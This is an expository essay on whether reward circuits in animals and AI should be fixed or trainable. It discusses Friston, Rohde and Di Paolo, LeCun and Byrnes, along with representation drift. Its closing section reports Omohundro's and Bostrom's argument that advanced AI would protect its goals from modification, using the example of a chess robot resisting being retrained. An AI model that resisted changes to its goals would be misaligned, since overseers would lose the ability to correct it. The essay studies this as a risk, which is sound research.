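### What this does to the argument for hardwiring

The model confirms the second step of the argument: a trainable circuit's reward can rise even when the animal gets nothing more from the world. This happens even with error correction. Once w reaches 1, the light and the sugar each add a signal of 1, so a single drop produces twice the reward it used to. When the sugar stops, the light still produces some reward for a while.

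But under error correction, the light can never produce more than ten drops' worth of unearned reward in total, however long the lamp keeps flashing. If an animal settles in front of the lamp when w = 0.6, w falls below 0.1 after 18 flashes without sugar. If sugar follows the light one time in ten, w hovers around 0.1, which is about right.

So it doesn't follow for every trainable circuit that the agent loses its standard for telling good learning from bad. The animal still has the sugar signal, and each time an expected drop doesn't come, the light becomes less rewarding. The argument does hold for gradient ascent and the simple Hebbian rule. Someone who assumes that all learning in a reward circuit must take one of those forms will naturally conclude that the circuit has to be untrainable.

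An important part of the case for hardwiring also still holds in this model, because error correction works only if u stays fixed. Suppose the sugar input could learn as well, and its strength grew by 10% with every drop. After 50 drops, sugar would be about 117 times as rewarding as at first, and the light's synapse would keep strengthening too. The circuit therefore needs at least one input that its own output does not train. This requirement is much weaker than a ban on all trainable inputs, but it fits the regress argument that learning has to start from something unlearned.

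### A simulated brain with a plastic value system

In the 1990s, neuroscientists built circuits of this kind based on Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, which treats learning as a selection process inside the brain. When a behaviour succeeds, a "value system" broadcasts a signal that strengthens the synapses involved. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, mention a value system for reaching, which becomes active when the hand comes close to its target. In the usual version of the theory, evolution specifies the value system and the animal's learning does not change it.

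Friston, Tononi and colleagues dropped that restriction in *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (1994). They distinguished innate value, the value system's response to cues that mattered in evolution, from value that initially neutral cues acquire. They mainly aimed to show that neutral cues acquire value if the value signal can also change the synapses that feed the value system.

Wu lists the model's main parts in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, a preprint that uses the model as its starting point. Simulated visual and auditory areas connect to the superior colliculus, which controls eye movements. The lateral hypothalamus produces the innate value signal. The central nucleus of the amygdala collects information about value and passes it to a diffuse value system, which regulates how much synapses change across the model.

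The hypothalamus supplies the two-input circuit's innate signal, u, and w is the strength of the synapses from the visual area to the amygdala. The connections from the visual area to the colliculus store the policy, because they determine where the eyes move. Learning can change both sets of connections but not the innate signal.

Friston and colleagues trained the model to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of its gaze, both with and without acquired value. According to Wu, they removed acquired value by cutting the connection from the visual area to the amygdala. The cut model could still learn, because the innate signal still reached the amygdala and the eye-movement connections were still plastic, but it learned less efficiently than the intact model. Since the two models differed only in this connection, this is good evidence that plastic inputs to the value system made learning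 more efficient in the simulation.

In a second experiment, Friston and colleagues trained the model with second-order conditioning. It learned to discriminate between sounds although no positive reinforcement followed its responses, and even when slight negative reinforcement followed them. Its sensory units also came to respond more strongly to the cues that had become valuable.

The most striking of these results is learning despite a slight penalty. Supporters of trainable inputs can use it to explain how an animal could master a long sequence of actions whose early steps are useless or mildly unpleasant, while defenders of hardwiring can cite it as a case of an acquired value overruling an innate one.

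We can use the two-input circuit to estimate how long such an overruling might last. If w starts at 1 and a mild sting with u = −0.2 now follows the light, the animal gets 1 from the light and −0.2 from the sting, so the experience is rewarding on balance. Error correction pulls w down towards −0.2, and from the 12th trial onwards the sting outweighs the light. Under this rule, acquired value can outweigh innate value only temporarily. These numbers come from the two-input circuit, not from Friston and colleagues' model, whose synapses needn't follow exactly this rule.

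### Darwin V

Sporns, Almassy and Edelman (2000) gave a modifiable value system to a robot called Darwin V. Some of the objects around it "tasted" bad, and the robot had an innate aversion to the taste. Meador and Cho (2012), in *Learning from Experience*, describe how the robot learned to recognise these objects by sight and avoid them before tasting them. The sight of the objects was neutral at first, but because it reliably came before the bad taste, it came to trigger the value system even without the taste.

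Without acquired value, such a habit would be hard to maintain. A robot that turns away in time never tastes the object, so its innate value signal is not triggered and no longer supports the habit. If the sight of the object can trigger the value signal, every encounter still supports the habit.

This is a practical advantage of trainable inputs, but it has a drawback. If someone replaces the bad-tasting objects with good ones that look identical, a robot that always turns away will not find out. Whether it ever approaches them again then depends on the learning rule. Under error correction, the aversion fades if the robot treats each sighting without a bad taste as evidence against the aversion. If the acquired signal helps to train itself, the aversion can last indefinitely.

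Wu argues for a self-sustaining loop of this kind. In his account, a creature with the connection from vision to the amygdala feels threatened when it sees something red and relieved when it turns away. The relief strengthens both the habit of turning away and the visual weights, so the sense of threat can deepen even if the creature never touches anything dangerous again. Wu calls the result an autonomous "subjective value world" and considers it the essence of cognition.

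Reward-gated Hebbian learning does something similar in the two-input circuit, with the sign reversed. If w starts at −0.1 and nothing bad ever follows the light, w becomes 10% more negative with each trial. Wu presents this as autonomy, but it is close to what a defender of hardwiring means by drift. Wu's main support for the idea is a thought experiment about two creatures, one with the connection and one without it. Neither Friston and colleagues' results nor Darwin V's depend on the signal strengthening by itself.

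These simulations also do not show that an agent needs trainable inputs to its value system to learn from predictive cues, because a fixed reward signal combined with a learned value function also produces second-order conditioning, as the sugar animal's tone and light illustrate. Meador and Cho tried to train a simulated robot this way to find a light and then use a sound as a guide to it. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the learned value of each action in each situation.

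The robot reached the light in only about 8.5% of trials in the first task and about 12% in the second. With a table that Meador and Cho filled in by hand, it succeeded in 64–73% of trials, so its learning went wrong before it had to use the sound. They blame the learning method's difficulty with continuous, noisy situations and delayed rewards, so the failure is not evidence against fixed rewards.

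### Is acquired value a prediction or a new reward?

*Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* says that acquired value makes a value system sensitive to stimuli that could not trigger it by themselves. Defenders of hardwiring can accept this description and still deny that the agent has gained a new reward. They can argue that acquired value is a learned prediction of innate value, so the robot is averse to the sight of an object only because it expects a bad taste. Both sides accept that predictions are learned.

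This reply has considerable support. Under error correction, w settles at the average amount of sugar that follows the light, as a prediction of sugar should. Friston and colleagues also found that the value system's responses transferred from one sense to another during learning, much as the prediction error moves from the sugar to the light.

Friston himself noticed the similarity early. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* (2012), he recalls telling Edelman's group that value learning had formal links with dynamic programming, a mathematical method that calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Edelman regarded such mathematics as a kind of disease, which he called "mathematosis", and sent Friston to the library for six months to read the great biologists. When they published the model, they put all the mathematics in an appendix.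 The defender needs the connection Friston saw, because the value functions of reinforcement learning also come from dynamic programming.

But a defender who replies this way gives up the strict version of the hardwiring claim. In Friston and colleagues' model, the synapses that feed the value system change through learning, and this improves the model's performance. The defender has to count only the innate input as the reward circuit and assign everything trainable to a separate predictor, even where both feed the same value system. This objection doesn't apply to LeCun's version of the claim, because it allows a trainable cost module next to an immutable one.

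The learned quantity w also does more than predict, because it changes which of two equally good options an animal prefers. With a standard value function, the animal's prediction cancels the sugar it expects, so a fully predicted drop brings no error. In the circuit r = u + w × x, nothing cancels, so the animal gets the full reward twice. If it were offered two spouts with the same sugar, one with a light and one without, it would learn to prefer the lit one, because a drop there brings a total reward of 2 instead of 1.

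The defender could fix this by having the circuit subtract the prediction when the sugar arrives. The circuit would then broadcast something like a prediction error, and "acquired value" would be another name for the familiar learned value. So whether the reply is correct depends on details that can differ between designs with very similar wiring diagrams.

The learning rule also matters, because a prediction should change when it turns out to be false. If w changes only when the light is paired with sugar, the light keeps its full reward permanently, even after the sugar stops. One could still call this a prediction, but no evidence could revise it, and the animal would treat the light exactly as it treats an innate reward. The disagreement about acquired value is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on which rule real synapses follow.

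Innate rewards may also be less fixed than u in the model. *On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 paper on conditioned reinforcement and social learning, argues that experience can change how much "innate incentives" matter to a particular person. These are things that almost everyone finds rewarding or unpleasant without having learned to. For example, repeated use of an addictive drug alters the nervous system and thereby changes the drug's value, and chronic pain also leads to long-term adaptations. According to the paper, any innate incentive should undergo milder changes of the same kind.

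These examples suggest that u is only roughly constant in a living animal, but they don't show that innate rewards can drift to any value. Tolerance to a drug changes how strongly the body responds to one substance, and it doesn't require learning that the drug predicts something else. If u changes slowly compared with w, error correction can keep the light's reward close to the sugar's current worth, but it can't detect that the sugar's worth has changed for the worse.

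### Value systems that cannot be separated from behaviour

Rohde and Di Paolo object to any separate value system, including a hardwired one. In their view, an agent's judgement of how well it is doing may depend on how it moves and senses, in which case no isolated part of the brain makes that judgement. They draw on the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska, who asked whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine". They also cite the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who described a trade-off in which a very specific value system leaves the agent little flexibility and a very general one gives it too little guidance.

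One test of the idea used a simulated two-wheeled robot with two light sensors, one pointing left and one pointing right. Each sensor could detect only whether light was present. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best controllers in a population, had to produce a robot that approached lights and continuously estimated how close it was to them. This estimate, the robot's "value signal", had no effect on its behaviour.

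The algorithm found a simple solution, and Rohde and Di Paolo analysed one robot that used it. The signal was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, about 0.5 when both did, and close to 0 when only the right one did or when there was no light. The rule "light on the left is good, light on the right is bad" makes no sense alone as a measure of distance, but it worked because of how this robot moved. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached in short, nearly straight runs, and then circled the light anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left.

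In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo used the value signal to train the robot. They kept the signal's own wiring fixed and let the evolutionary algorithm, now standing in for learning within a lifetime, adjust only three connections from the sensors to the motors. The algorithm selected for a high value signal. Light-seeking deteriorated quickly, and after 50 generations the robot was avoiding the light. It had become better at stimulating its left sensor alone, which was no longer related to reaching the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this "semantic drift".

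This experiment suggests that hardwiring alone can't be relied on to keep an agent's motives on course. The value signal was completely untrainable, yet the behaviour it rewarded changed from seeking the light to avoiding it. That change required learning only outside the value system.

Further runs showed that the signal was sensitive to changes in the robot's behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo started with robots that were already good at finding lights, and evolved the value estimate either with the robot's behaviour held fixed or with both free to change. Both light-seeking and estimation were better on average when the behaviour stayed fixed. They had expected the opposite, because a robot whose behaviour could change could adapt its movements to make its distance easier to judge. Instead, when both could change, good solutions repeatedly appeared and then deteriorated.

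They also let the estimate feed back into the robot's control network. In some of the resulting robots, finding the light depended on the neuron that produced the estimate, but that neuron worked by inverting the signal from the right sensor and slowing the right motor. An observer recording from this neuron would see its activity rise as the robot did better and might conclude that it was part of a value system. Neuroscientists looking for value signals in brains risk misreading a correlation in the same way.

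Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that a value system can guide learning only if designers or evolution separate it fully from behaviour and fix its meaning in advance. They doubt that a living body, whose parts change constantly, could keep any component that isolated. They add that such a rigid system could never generate new values for situations that an animal's ancestors did not meet.

Friston also moved away from separate value functions. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, propose that valuable behaviour comes from gathering evidence for the agent's model of the world, which includes prior beliefs about the states it ought to occupy. On this account, a creature seeks warmth because it expects to be warm and acts to make that expectation come true. This removes the separate value system, but one can still ask whether those prior beliefs are hardwired or can be changed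 by learning.

Rohde and Di Paolo's experiments do not establish their conclusion. The evolutionary algorithm selected the value signal for how well it tracked the progress of a robot that could already find lights, not for how well it guided learning. Natural selection, by contrast, would have removed animals whose value systems trained them to avoid food. Rohde and Di Paolo note that the task required no learning within the robot's lifetime. A taste receptor would also guide learning much better than the robot's left sensor, because sugar on the tongue usually means energy however the animal found it.

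The claim that a fixed value system rules out new values is also too strong. In the two-input circuit, the light becomes rewarding even though u never changes. A sound, a place or a face that no ancestor encountered could become rewarding in the same way. Under error correction, these stimuli stay rewarding only as long as they lead to something innately rewarding. This restricts what the animal can come to want, but a very wide range of things can lead to sugar, warmth or company.

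## How a fixed reward circuit can produce new wants, and what learned inputs do to it

In the two-input circuit, the light became rewarding although the innate input never changed. LeCun's proposal for machines and Steven Byrnes's for the brain apply the same principle to complete agents. In both, the circuit that computes reward is fixed and nearly everything else learns, and LeCun and Byrnes still expect new wants to appear.

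### A critic that learns to predict discomfort

In LeCun's design, the immutable intrinsic cost module computes the machine's discomfort. Passages that Byrnes quotes from the paper suggest that external force overloads, dangerous heat, heavy power consumption or a low battery could cause discomfort in a robot. The machine stores past states of the world together with the discomfort that followed them, and a trainable module, the critic, learns from these memories to predict the discomfort that will follow a given state.

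Suppose a delivery robot's battery runs low whenever it climbs a certain hill. Its intrinsic cost module contains nothing about hills, but its critic learns to predict discomfort at the foot of this one. When the robot next plans a route, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts where they would lead, and the cost modules score the predicted states. The actor adjusts the sequence to minimize the expected cost. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. It now avoids the hill and heads for charging points, though its engineers programmed neither preference.

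LeCun compares pain and pleasure in animals to the output of the intrinsic cost module, and fear and elation to the predictions of the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which summarises the design, also assigns the influence of culture, norms and other people to the critic. On this view, much of the difference between adults' motives would come from learned predictions. But the critic predicts only intrinsic cost, so a machine could come to value politeness only if rudeness tended to lead to something that the intrinsic cost module registers, such as the loss of human company. The proposal was far from complete when Meta AI presented it in 2022, and exactly how to train the critic was still an open question.

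The intrinsic cost module is immutable, but LeCun allows another module, the configurator, to modulate its output so that the machine behaves differently at different times, much as hunger changes an animal's behavior. The configurator also prepares the other modules for the task at hand. Meta AI expects engineers to train it, and if it learns, then a learned signal changes the output of the cost module. Under the strict version of the hardwiring argument, the reward circuit can have no trainable inputs, which would seem to rule out this part of LeCun's own design.

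### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain in a similar way. His "learning subsystem" takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia. He argues that it learns from scratch, meaning that genes lay out its architecture and learning rules, but its connections start out with no useful content and its early outputs are practically random. The "steering subsystem" consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes treats it as hardwired to a first approximation, though he allows for innate rules that rewire it after particular experiences.

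The steering subsystem supplies reward and other training signals. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game's score trains it, and Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a human's differ in much the same way. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and the human's might reward high social status. He takes the differences between species in the relative size of the learning parts as a hint about intelligence. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with those parts, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 51% in chickens and 87% in humans.

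This division rests partly on the claim that genes cannot directly specify learned concepts. Mice run when a dark patch expands quickly in the upper part of their view, because such a patch often means a diving bird. To build this reflex, the genome has to connect a detector for dark patches to a circuit for running. The visual cortex can't provide the detector, because it learns its patterns from experience. Different mice may store the pattern in different neurons, and some may not store it in the cortex at all, so the genome can't specify in advance where to attach the connection. According to Byrnes, this is why mammals have a second visual system in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, which doesn't depend on what the cortex has learned. Taste signals likewise go both to the cortex and to a separate nucleus in the brainstem.

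The same reasoning applies to debt, popularity and soy sauce. No genome can connect a reward circuit to the neurons for "debt" if those neurons come to represent debt only through learning. The argument would be weaker if the cortex stored particular contents in predictable places, because genes could then direct a connection to the right region, but they still couldn't specify the right neurons within it. Byrnes presents this view as his own current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

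A hardwired circuit can still respond to a thought about soy sauce if something translates the thought into signals the circuit can use. Byrnes proposes a layer of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, which he calls thought assessors. Each one receives activity from across the cortex and learns to predict one particular innate signal, such as a sweet taste, salivation or goosebumps. The genome only has to specify which output belongs to which assessor and which innate signal trains it, so it doesn't have to encode anything about soy sauce.

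The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger and other bodily states. It then produces valence, a signal that serves as the brain's overall estimate of how good or bad the current thought is. A thought with positive valence persists and can guide action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and another takes its place.

### From a first bite to a plan

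Byrnes illustrates this with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake that he ate once, enjoyed enormously and has wanted ever since. Before the first bite, he already had a model of the world that included cakes, forks and bakeries, which he had learned mainly by predicting what he would see, hear and feel. Such learning needs no reward, because each prediction can be checked against what happens next. If asked, he would have said that the cake would be very good, but his assessors, which he can't control at will, predicted only mild pleasure.

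When he took the bite, the taste signals went to the cortex and the brainstem. Hardwired circuits in the brainstem responded to the cake's taste and texture in a way that depended on his bodily state. They made him salivate, released hormones and changed his heart rate, and the valence rose sharply.

The assessors had predicted too little, so the steering subsystem sent correction signals that raised their predictions, much as the unexpected sugar raised the value of the light. The correction strengthened connections from whatever was active in the cortex at the time, including the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta". As a result, that concept alone could trigger a learned counterpart to the hardwired response to certain tastes.

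Two years later, the cake doesn't need to be present. Byrnes describes a sequence of thoughts: idle musing about the cake, a hypothetical plan to get it, a firm decision to do so, and the thought of a fork on its way to the mouth. The later thoughts often come shortly before eating the cake, and the earlier ones often come shortly before those. Value can therefore spread back through the sequence, much as it spread from the sugar to the light. A workable plan to get the cake has a higher valence than a daydream about it, so when the plan comes to mind, it tends to stay.

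A reader objected that, on this account, daydreams should motivate people more than practical plans. Vividly imagining the cake probably activates the concept of eating it far more strongly than looking up a cash machine in order to buy eggs and milk, yet going to the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal that distinguishes viable plans from fantasies, since people can easily tell them apart. The assessors would learn early in life that this signal predicts good outcomes. When he revised his account in January 2026, he stopped taking a position on what the signal is, and he describes this step as the least rigorous part of the account.

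Nausea shows what the hardwired part contributes after learning. Suppose he feels sick when he picks up the phone to order a cake for next week. One of his assessors predicts that the call will lead to eating. The steering subsystem combines this prediction with his nausea and lowers the valence, so ordering the cake feels slightly disgusting, even though he knows he will be well by then. He may order it anyway, perhaps because he also thinks of himself as a person who plans ahead, and that thought has a positive valence. An innate circuit can influence the call, even though his ancestors never ordered food by phone, because a learned prediction connects the call to eating.

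By the end of the story, Byrnes has a new explicit goal, and he pursues it by dropping hints to his family before his birthday. His model of the world, his assessments and his behaviour have changed, but the brainstem circuit that responds to sweet food works exactly as it did before the first bite.

*Social agency* disputes that the order shows planning. It argues that Byrnes has learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering it, and that he simply follows the association. If his usual bakery closed, a planner would look for another or find a recipe, but a mere association would give him no reason to do either. The reward circuit can stay fixed on either account. But if *Social agency* is right, learning has given him a new policy, and it is less clear that he has a new goal.

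Cake is also an easy case because it activates an innate taste circuit so directly. Byrnes sometimes wants to do a silly dance in front of a full-length mirror, and he says nobody knows which hardwired circuits produce that wish. His claim that all human goals ultimately derive from such circuits is a hypothesis with one well-developed example. Altruism and the desire for status are much harder to explain this way, and he regards them as unsolved.

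Learning might even make an innate drive unnecessary. Byrnes expects a future general AI to need an innate reward for curiosity early in training, when it knows nothing about the world or itself. He thinks its designers could probably switch the reward off later. By then the AI would have learned that seeking information helps it achieve other goals, such as designing a better solar cell, and would keep exploring for that reason.

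Byrnes's design doesn't meet the strict version of hardwiring either. When someone thinks about next week's cake, the steering subsystem has no taste to respond to, so it often outputs the valence that the assessors predict. It overrides the prediction when it has better information, such as an actual taste or a pain. Whenever it uses the prediction, trainable synapses in the striatum determine the hardwired circuit's output. Byrnes accordingly describes valence as a mixture of reward function and value function.

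The overrides tie the valence assessor's guesses to what actually happens. If the steering subsystem used every guess unchanged, the valence assessor would only learn to match its own slightly later guesses, and a high value could persist for years even if no cake ever came.

### A frozen circuit can change what it rewards

If a reward circuit gets its inputs from a part of the brain that learns, what it responds to, and therefore what it rewards, may change even if every synapse within the circuit and onto it is frozen.

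We can see this by giving the sugar animal two neurons, A and B, which together represent sugar and light. The reward circuit receives A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of 0, and both weights are permanently frozen. At first, A responds only to sugar and B only to light. As the animal learns more about the world, the code gradually changes:

A = cos θ × sugar + sin θ × light

B = cos θ × light − sin θ × sugar

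The angle θ starts at 0 and measures how far the code has turned. At every angle, the two neurons together still encode the exact amounts of sugar and light, so the rest of the animal's brain can predict events just as well once it has adjusted to the new code. But the frozen circuit passes on only the activity of A.

| Angle of the code | Reward from sugar | Reward from light |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
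| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |

At 90 degrees, the animal finds the light exactly as rewarding as it once found sugar, and no longer finds sugar rewarding at all. To keep rewarding only sugar, the circuit would have had to change its weights along with the code, to cos θ for A and −sin θ for B. So plastic synapses may keep a motive the same when the code changes.

This example shows only what could happen, since a learning system may leave its code more or less unchanged. But the usual aims of perceptual learning don't prevent the code from rotating. Meta AI lists four criteria for training the representations in LeCun's world model. The codes for two related inputs, such as successive video clips, should each be as informative as possible about their input. The second code should be as predictable as possible from the first, and the predictor should need as little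 extra information as possible. A rotated code contains the same information as the original and permits the same predictions, so it meets these criteria equally well.

The problem is worse if reward trains perception. LeCun makes his cost module differentiable, so the machine can compute how each small change elsewhere in the system would alter its cost. In his design, the perception module is among the parts that can use this information, for learning as well as planning. Suppose the sugar animal changed the strength of the light's effect on neuron A in whatever direction brought more reward. The effect would keep growing, as it did under gradient ascent in the two-input circuit, but the growth would now be in perception, where an immutable reward circuit can't prevent it. Designers can avoid this by letting only prediction errors train perception, but they would still have to deal with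 a code that turns for other reasons.

### What LeCun's cost module receives

Whether this problem arises in LeCun's machine depends on the input to its cost module, and readers disagreed about that input. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagined a module that scored video frames. A commenter replied that the module receives latent variables, the internal quantities the machine has learned to use to describe the world, rather than raw sensory data.

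The commenter seems to be right, since the module receives the machine's own estimate of the state of the world. LeCun writes that the module can also receive future states that the world model predicts, and in his lecture slides the immutable and trainable costs are both functions of the same state. This design makes sense because the machine plans by predicting future states in its own abstract representation, and a module that could score only camera images could not score most of those predictions.

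Byrnes answered that he had considered this reading but left it out because he wasn't sure of it. He granted that learned variables might help the module respond more sensibly to unfamiliar situations, but saw no reason why they would solve the problem completely. They also make it harder to train the module on people's judgements of good and bad before freezing it. If someone near the machine feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which fact the machine is thinking about, and the people labelling can't easily see that. Byrnes also asked how an immutable module could work when the variables it receives keep changing, and admitted he was confused about this.

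Another commenter thought the line between mutable and immutable was not very important. In this view, an "immutable" module is one that learns very slowly, because engineers revise it only between versions of the machine. The commenter suggested that the world model could also learn slowly enough for the critic, the monitoring tools and the people around the machine to keep up, which might require its higher levels to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. The commenter also recalled a plan in LeCun's paper to train separate networks that would translate the machine's internal states into readable text, but could not find the passage.

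Slow learning only delays the problem, because small changes add up. If the sugar animal's code turned by one degree a month, after seven and a half years its frozen circuit would reward light instead of sugar. Someone would have to revise the circuit before then, so it would not be immutable over the period that matters. A machine whose higher-level understanding hardly changes for five years would also lack much of the learning ability LeCun wants. If a translator were placed between perception and the cost module, engineers would have to retrain it whenever the code changed. It would then be a trainable connection into the reward circuit.

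Engineers could instead give the cost module its own frozen copy of the perception system, so that the module's input would keep its meaning. But the copy would lack anything the machine had learned since, and the module couldn't use it to evaluate futures that the machine simulates in its newer internal representation.

### Diamonds, faith and the poor

Herd and colleagues call this kind of change representation drift. An agent reinterprets the world as it learns, so the same goal leads to different behaviour. In their mildest example, a person decides that cows are pets and deserve the same protection as other pets. The rule "protect pets" hasn't changed, but it now covers many more animals.

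A harder version is the ontology identification problem, which Herd and colleagues take from a 2016 dissertation by Pärnpuu. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things in its model of the world. In Pärnpuu's example, designers build an agent to produce as much diamond as possible, and they define diamond by how its carbon atoms bond to one another. Few goals are easier to define, but when the agent learns about quarks, its improved model may no longer contain carbon atoms as basic objects.

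No one has altered the agent's goal, but the agent must now work out which arrangements of smaller particles count as carbon. If nothing in its new model matches the old definition of carbon, every plan scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. If the wrong arrangement matches, the agent may fill warehouses with something that isn't diamond.

Herd and colleagues expect more trouble with goals people actually care about. Nobody has a physical description of human happiness, and people arguably don't know quite what they mean by the word. An agent might begin by making people happy in ordinary ways, then conclude as its understanding grows that forcing heroin on them would serve the goal better.

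Their strict form of hardwiring increases this risk because only the original goals are valued for themselves, so everything depends on how the agent interprets a few definitions. To keep that interpretation from drifting, the designers would have to specify the goal completely by hand, without relying on the agent's growing intelligence. Herd and colleagues consider this impossible or impractically slow for a goal such as human happiness.

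The Christian who loses his faith but still helps the poor illustrates the alternative. If he had worked out the worth of charity each time from his original goal, a blessed afterlife, charity would have lost its worth to him when he stopped believing. He could still value it because it had acquired value of its own.

A diamond-maker with this kind of motivation might have come to value hardness, sparkle and the routine of a well-run workshop. If its understanding of physics changed, these values would still lead it to roughly the right objects, but it might also come to value cut glass. Herd and colleagues see this as the trade-off against hardwired goals. When value spreads by association, representation drift is much less dangerous, but motives can shift. Richard Loosemore's proposed motivation system, in which very many concepts carry value, relies on the same protection as the believer's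 charity.

Acquired values can fade at different speeds, so the trade-off allows choices between the two extremes. Under error correction in the two-input circuit, with a learning rate of 0.1, an acquired value falls to about half after seven unrewarded trials. A believer who learned that quickly would soon stop helping the poor, unless something else rewarded him. With a rate of 0.001, the same fall takes almost 700 trials, which might give him time to find other reasons to help. But the slower rate would also raise the light's total unearned reward from ten drops' worth of sugar to 1,000. It protects charity and stamp collecting equally, so designers who want only the good values to last need some other way to distinguish them from the rest.

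Herd and colleagues think that adding a strong goal of checking with people is wise but incomplete. The agent could also come to interpret the words differently in an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like". If the definition of whom to obey is rigid, people could exploit flaws in it to take control of the agent.

### Innate detectors

A fixed circuit avoids representation drift if its inputs come from detectors that don't learn. The mouse's escape reflex gets its input from the superior colliculus, and learning about birds doesn't change what the mouse's detector responds to. A robot's intrinsic cost could similarly get some of its input from a thermometer and a battery gauge. The diamond-maker's difficulty doesn't arise for sugar either, because a chemist who learns about quarks still finds sugar sweet.

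But simple detectors respond only to simple things, such as battery charge. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could also include a good feeling when the machine perceives joy in nearby humans, and to recognise joy a machine needs to have learned a great deal about faces, voices and situations. The parts of the module that protect the robot could therefore have fixed inputs, but the parts meant to make it kind to people probably could not.

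An innate detector can also respond to the wrong thing, because its physical trigger stays the same even if that trigger no longer accompanies whatever made it useful. For example, an umbrella can trigger a detector for dark patches that expand overhead. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes that proposes changes to LeCun's architecture, gives human examples such as social media, pornography, online dating and destructive ideologies, which all exploit drives that evolved before these things existed. Learning can also cause this mismatch. After the movements of Rohde and Di Paolo's robot had changed, its fixed light sensor no longer indicated progress towards the light.

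### Retraining against innate signals

In Byrnes's design, by contrast, the thought assessors don't need a frozen code for learned concepts, because innate signals keep retraining the assessors. If the cortex began to represent cake differently, the assessors might predict the wrong taste at first, but eating cake a few more times would correct their predictions.

We can test this by adding an assessor to the sugar animal whose code rotates. The assessor receives neurons A and B through plastic weights and learns to predict the signal from the tongue. Each day the animal meets sugar once without the light, and the light once without sugar. On each occasion, the assessor corrects a tenth of its error. Its responses settle at levels that depend on how fast the code turns:

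| | Response to sugar | Response to light |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen circuit, after 90 days at 1° a day | 0 | 1 |
| Retrained assessor, 1° a day | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Retrained assessor, 10° a day | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The assessor keeps up with the code when it turns slowly, and makes only a small error about the light. When the code turns ten times as fast, the corrections come too late, and the assessor responds more to the light than to sugar. Slow learning in the world model therefore does help preserve a motive, as the second commenter proposed, but only as long as something else keeps correcting the connections that depend on that model.

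LeCun's machine would benefit less from this kind of correction, because the intrinsic cost module that the critic learns from receives the same changing code as the critic. If the code changed so that the module rewarded light instead of sugar, the critic would learn to predict light. The critic's training data could also go out of date, because the machine stores past states in the code it used at the time. To update them, it would have to keep the original sensory data and encode them again. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem has its own sensory inputs, so its corrections don't depend on what the cortex has learned.

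Even there, retraining works only for things an innate detector can check. Eating another slice of prinsesstårta can correct an assessment of the cake, but the diamond-maker can't learn from taste or pain which particles count as carbon, and the believer can't confirm his expectation of heaven during his lifetime. Motives that depend on such ideas can only be corrected indirectly, for example by other people's approval, and may drift toward whatever those people approve of.

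Corrections also come only after the agent has acted. Byrnes points out that LeCun's critic would have to judge plans unlike anything in the machine's experience. The machine would search for the plans that the critic rates best, and some would rate well only because the critic was mistaken. A person who overrates a cake can learn of the mistake from one disappointing slice, but a machine that can invent new technology might carry out an irreversible plan before any innate signal shows that the critic was wrong.

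## Whether an agent would choose to change its own motivations

The delivery robot, the believer and the sugar animal all acquired or lost motives without choosing to. An agent that understood its own workings could also rewrite its goals on purpose, and many defenders of hardwiring want to lock the reward circuit to prevent this. But the lock is needed only if the agent would otherwise rewrite its goals, and a well-known argument suggests that it usually wouldn't.

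### Why a planner would keep its goals

A planner predicts where each action would lead and compares the results by how well they serve its goals. It judges the action of rewriting its goals in the same way, using the goals it has at the time. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers as well, the robot would resist, because it would end up playing less chess. It would enjoy the checkers afterwards, but that wouldn't affect its decision, because it currently wants only chess.

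The argument is best known from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who concludes in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might go, according to how much the agent wants it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may not care which copy survives, as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

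Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely drop a subgoal when it learns of a better route. A planner built to LeCun's design would therefore protect its intrinsic cost, which is roughly the part LeCun wants to keep fixed, and would welcome corrections to its learned predictions.

Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter, or it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. People who decide to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. People often seem happy to let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what those values are.

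### Three ways to score a change of goals

The argument assumes that a planner scores the future by its present goals and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues tested these assumptions mathematically. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. They deliberately overstate the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time.

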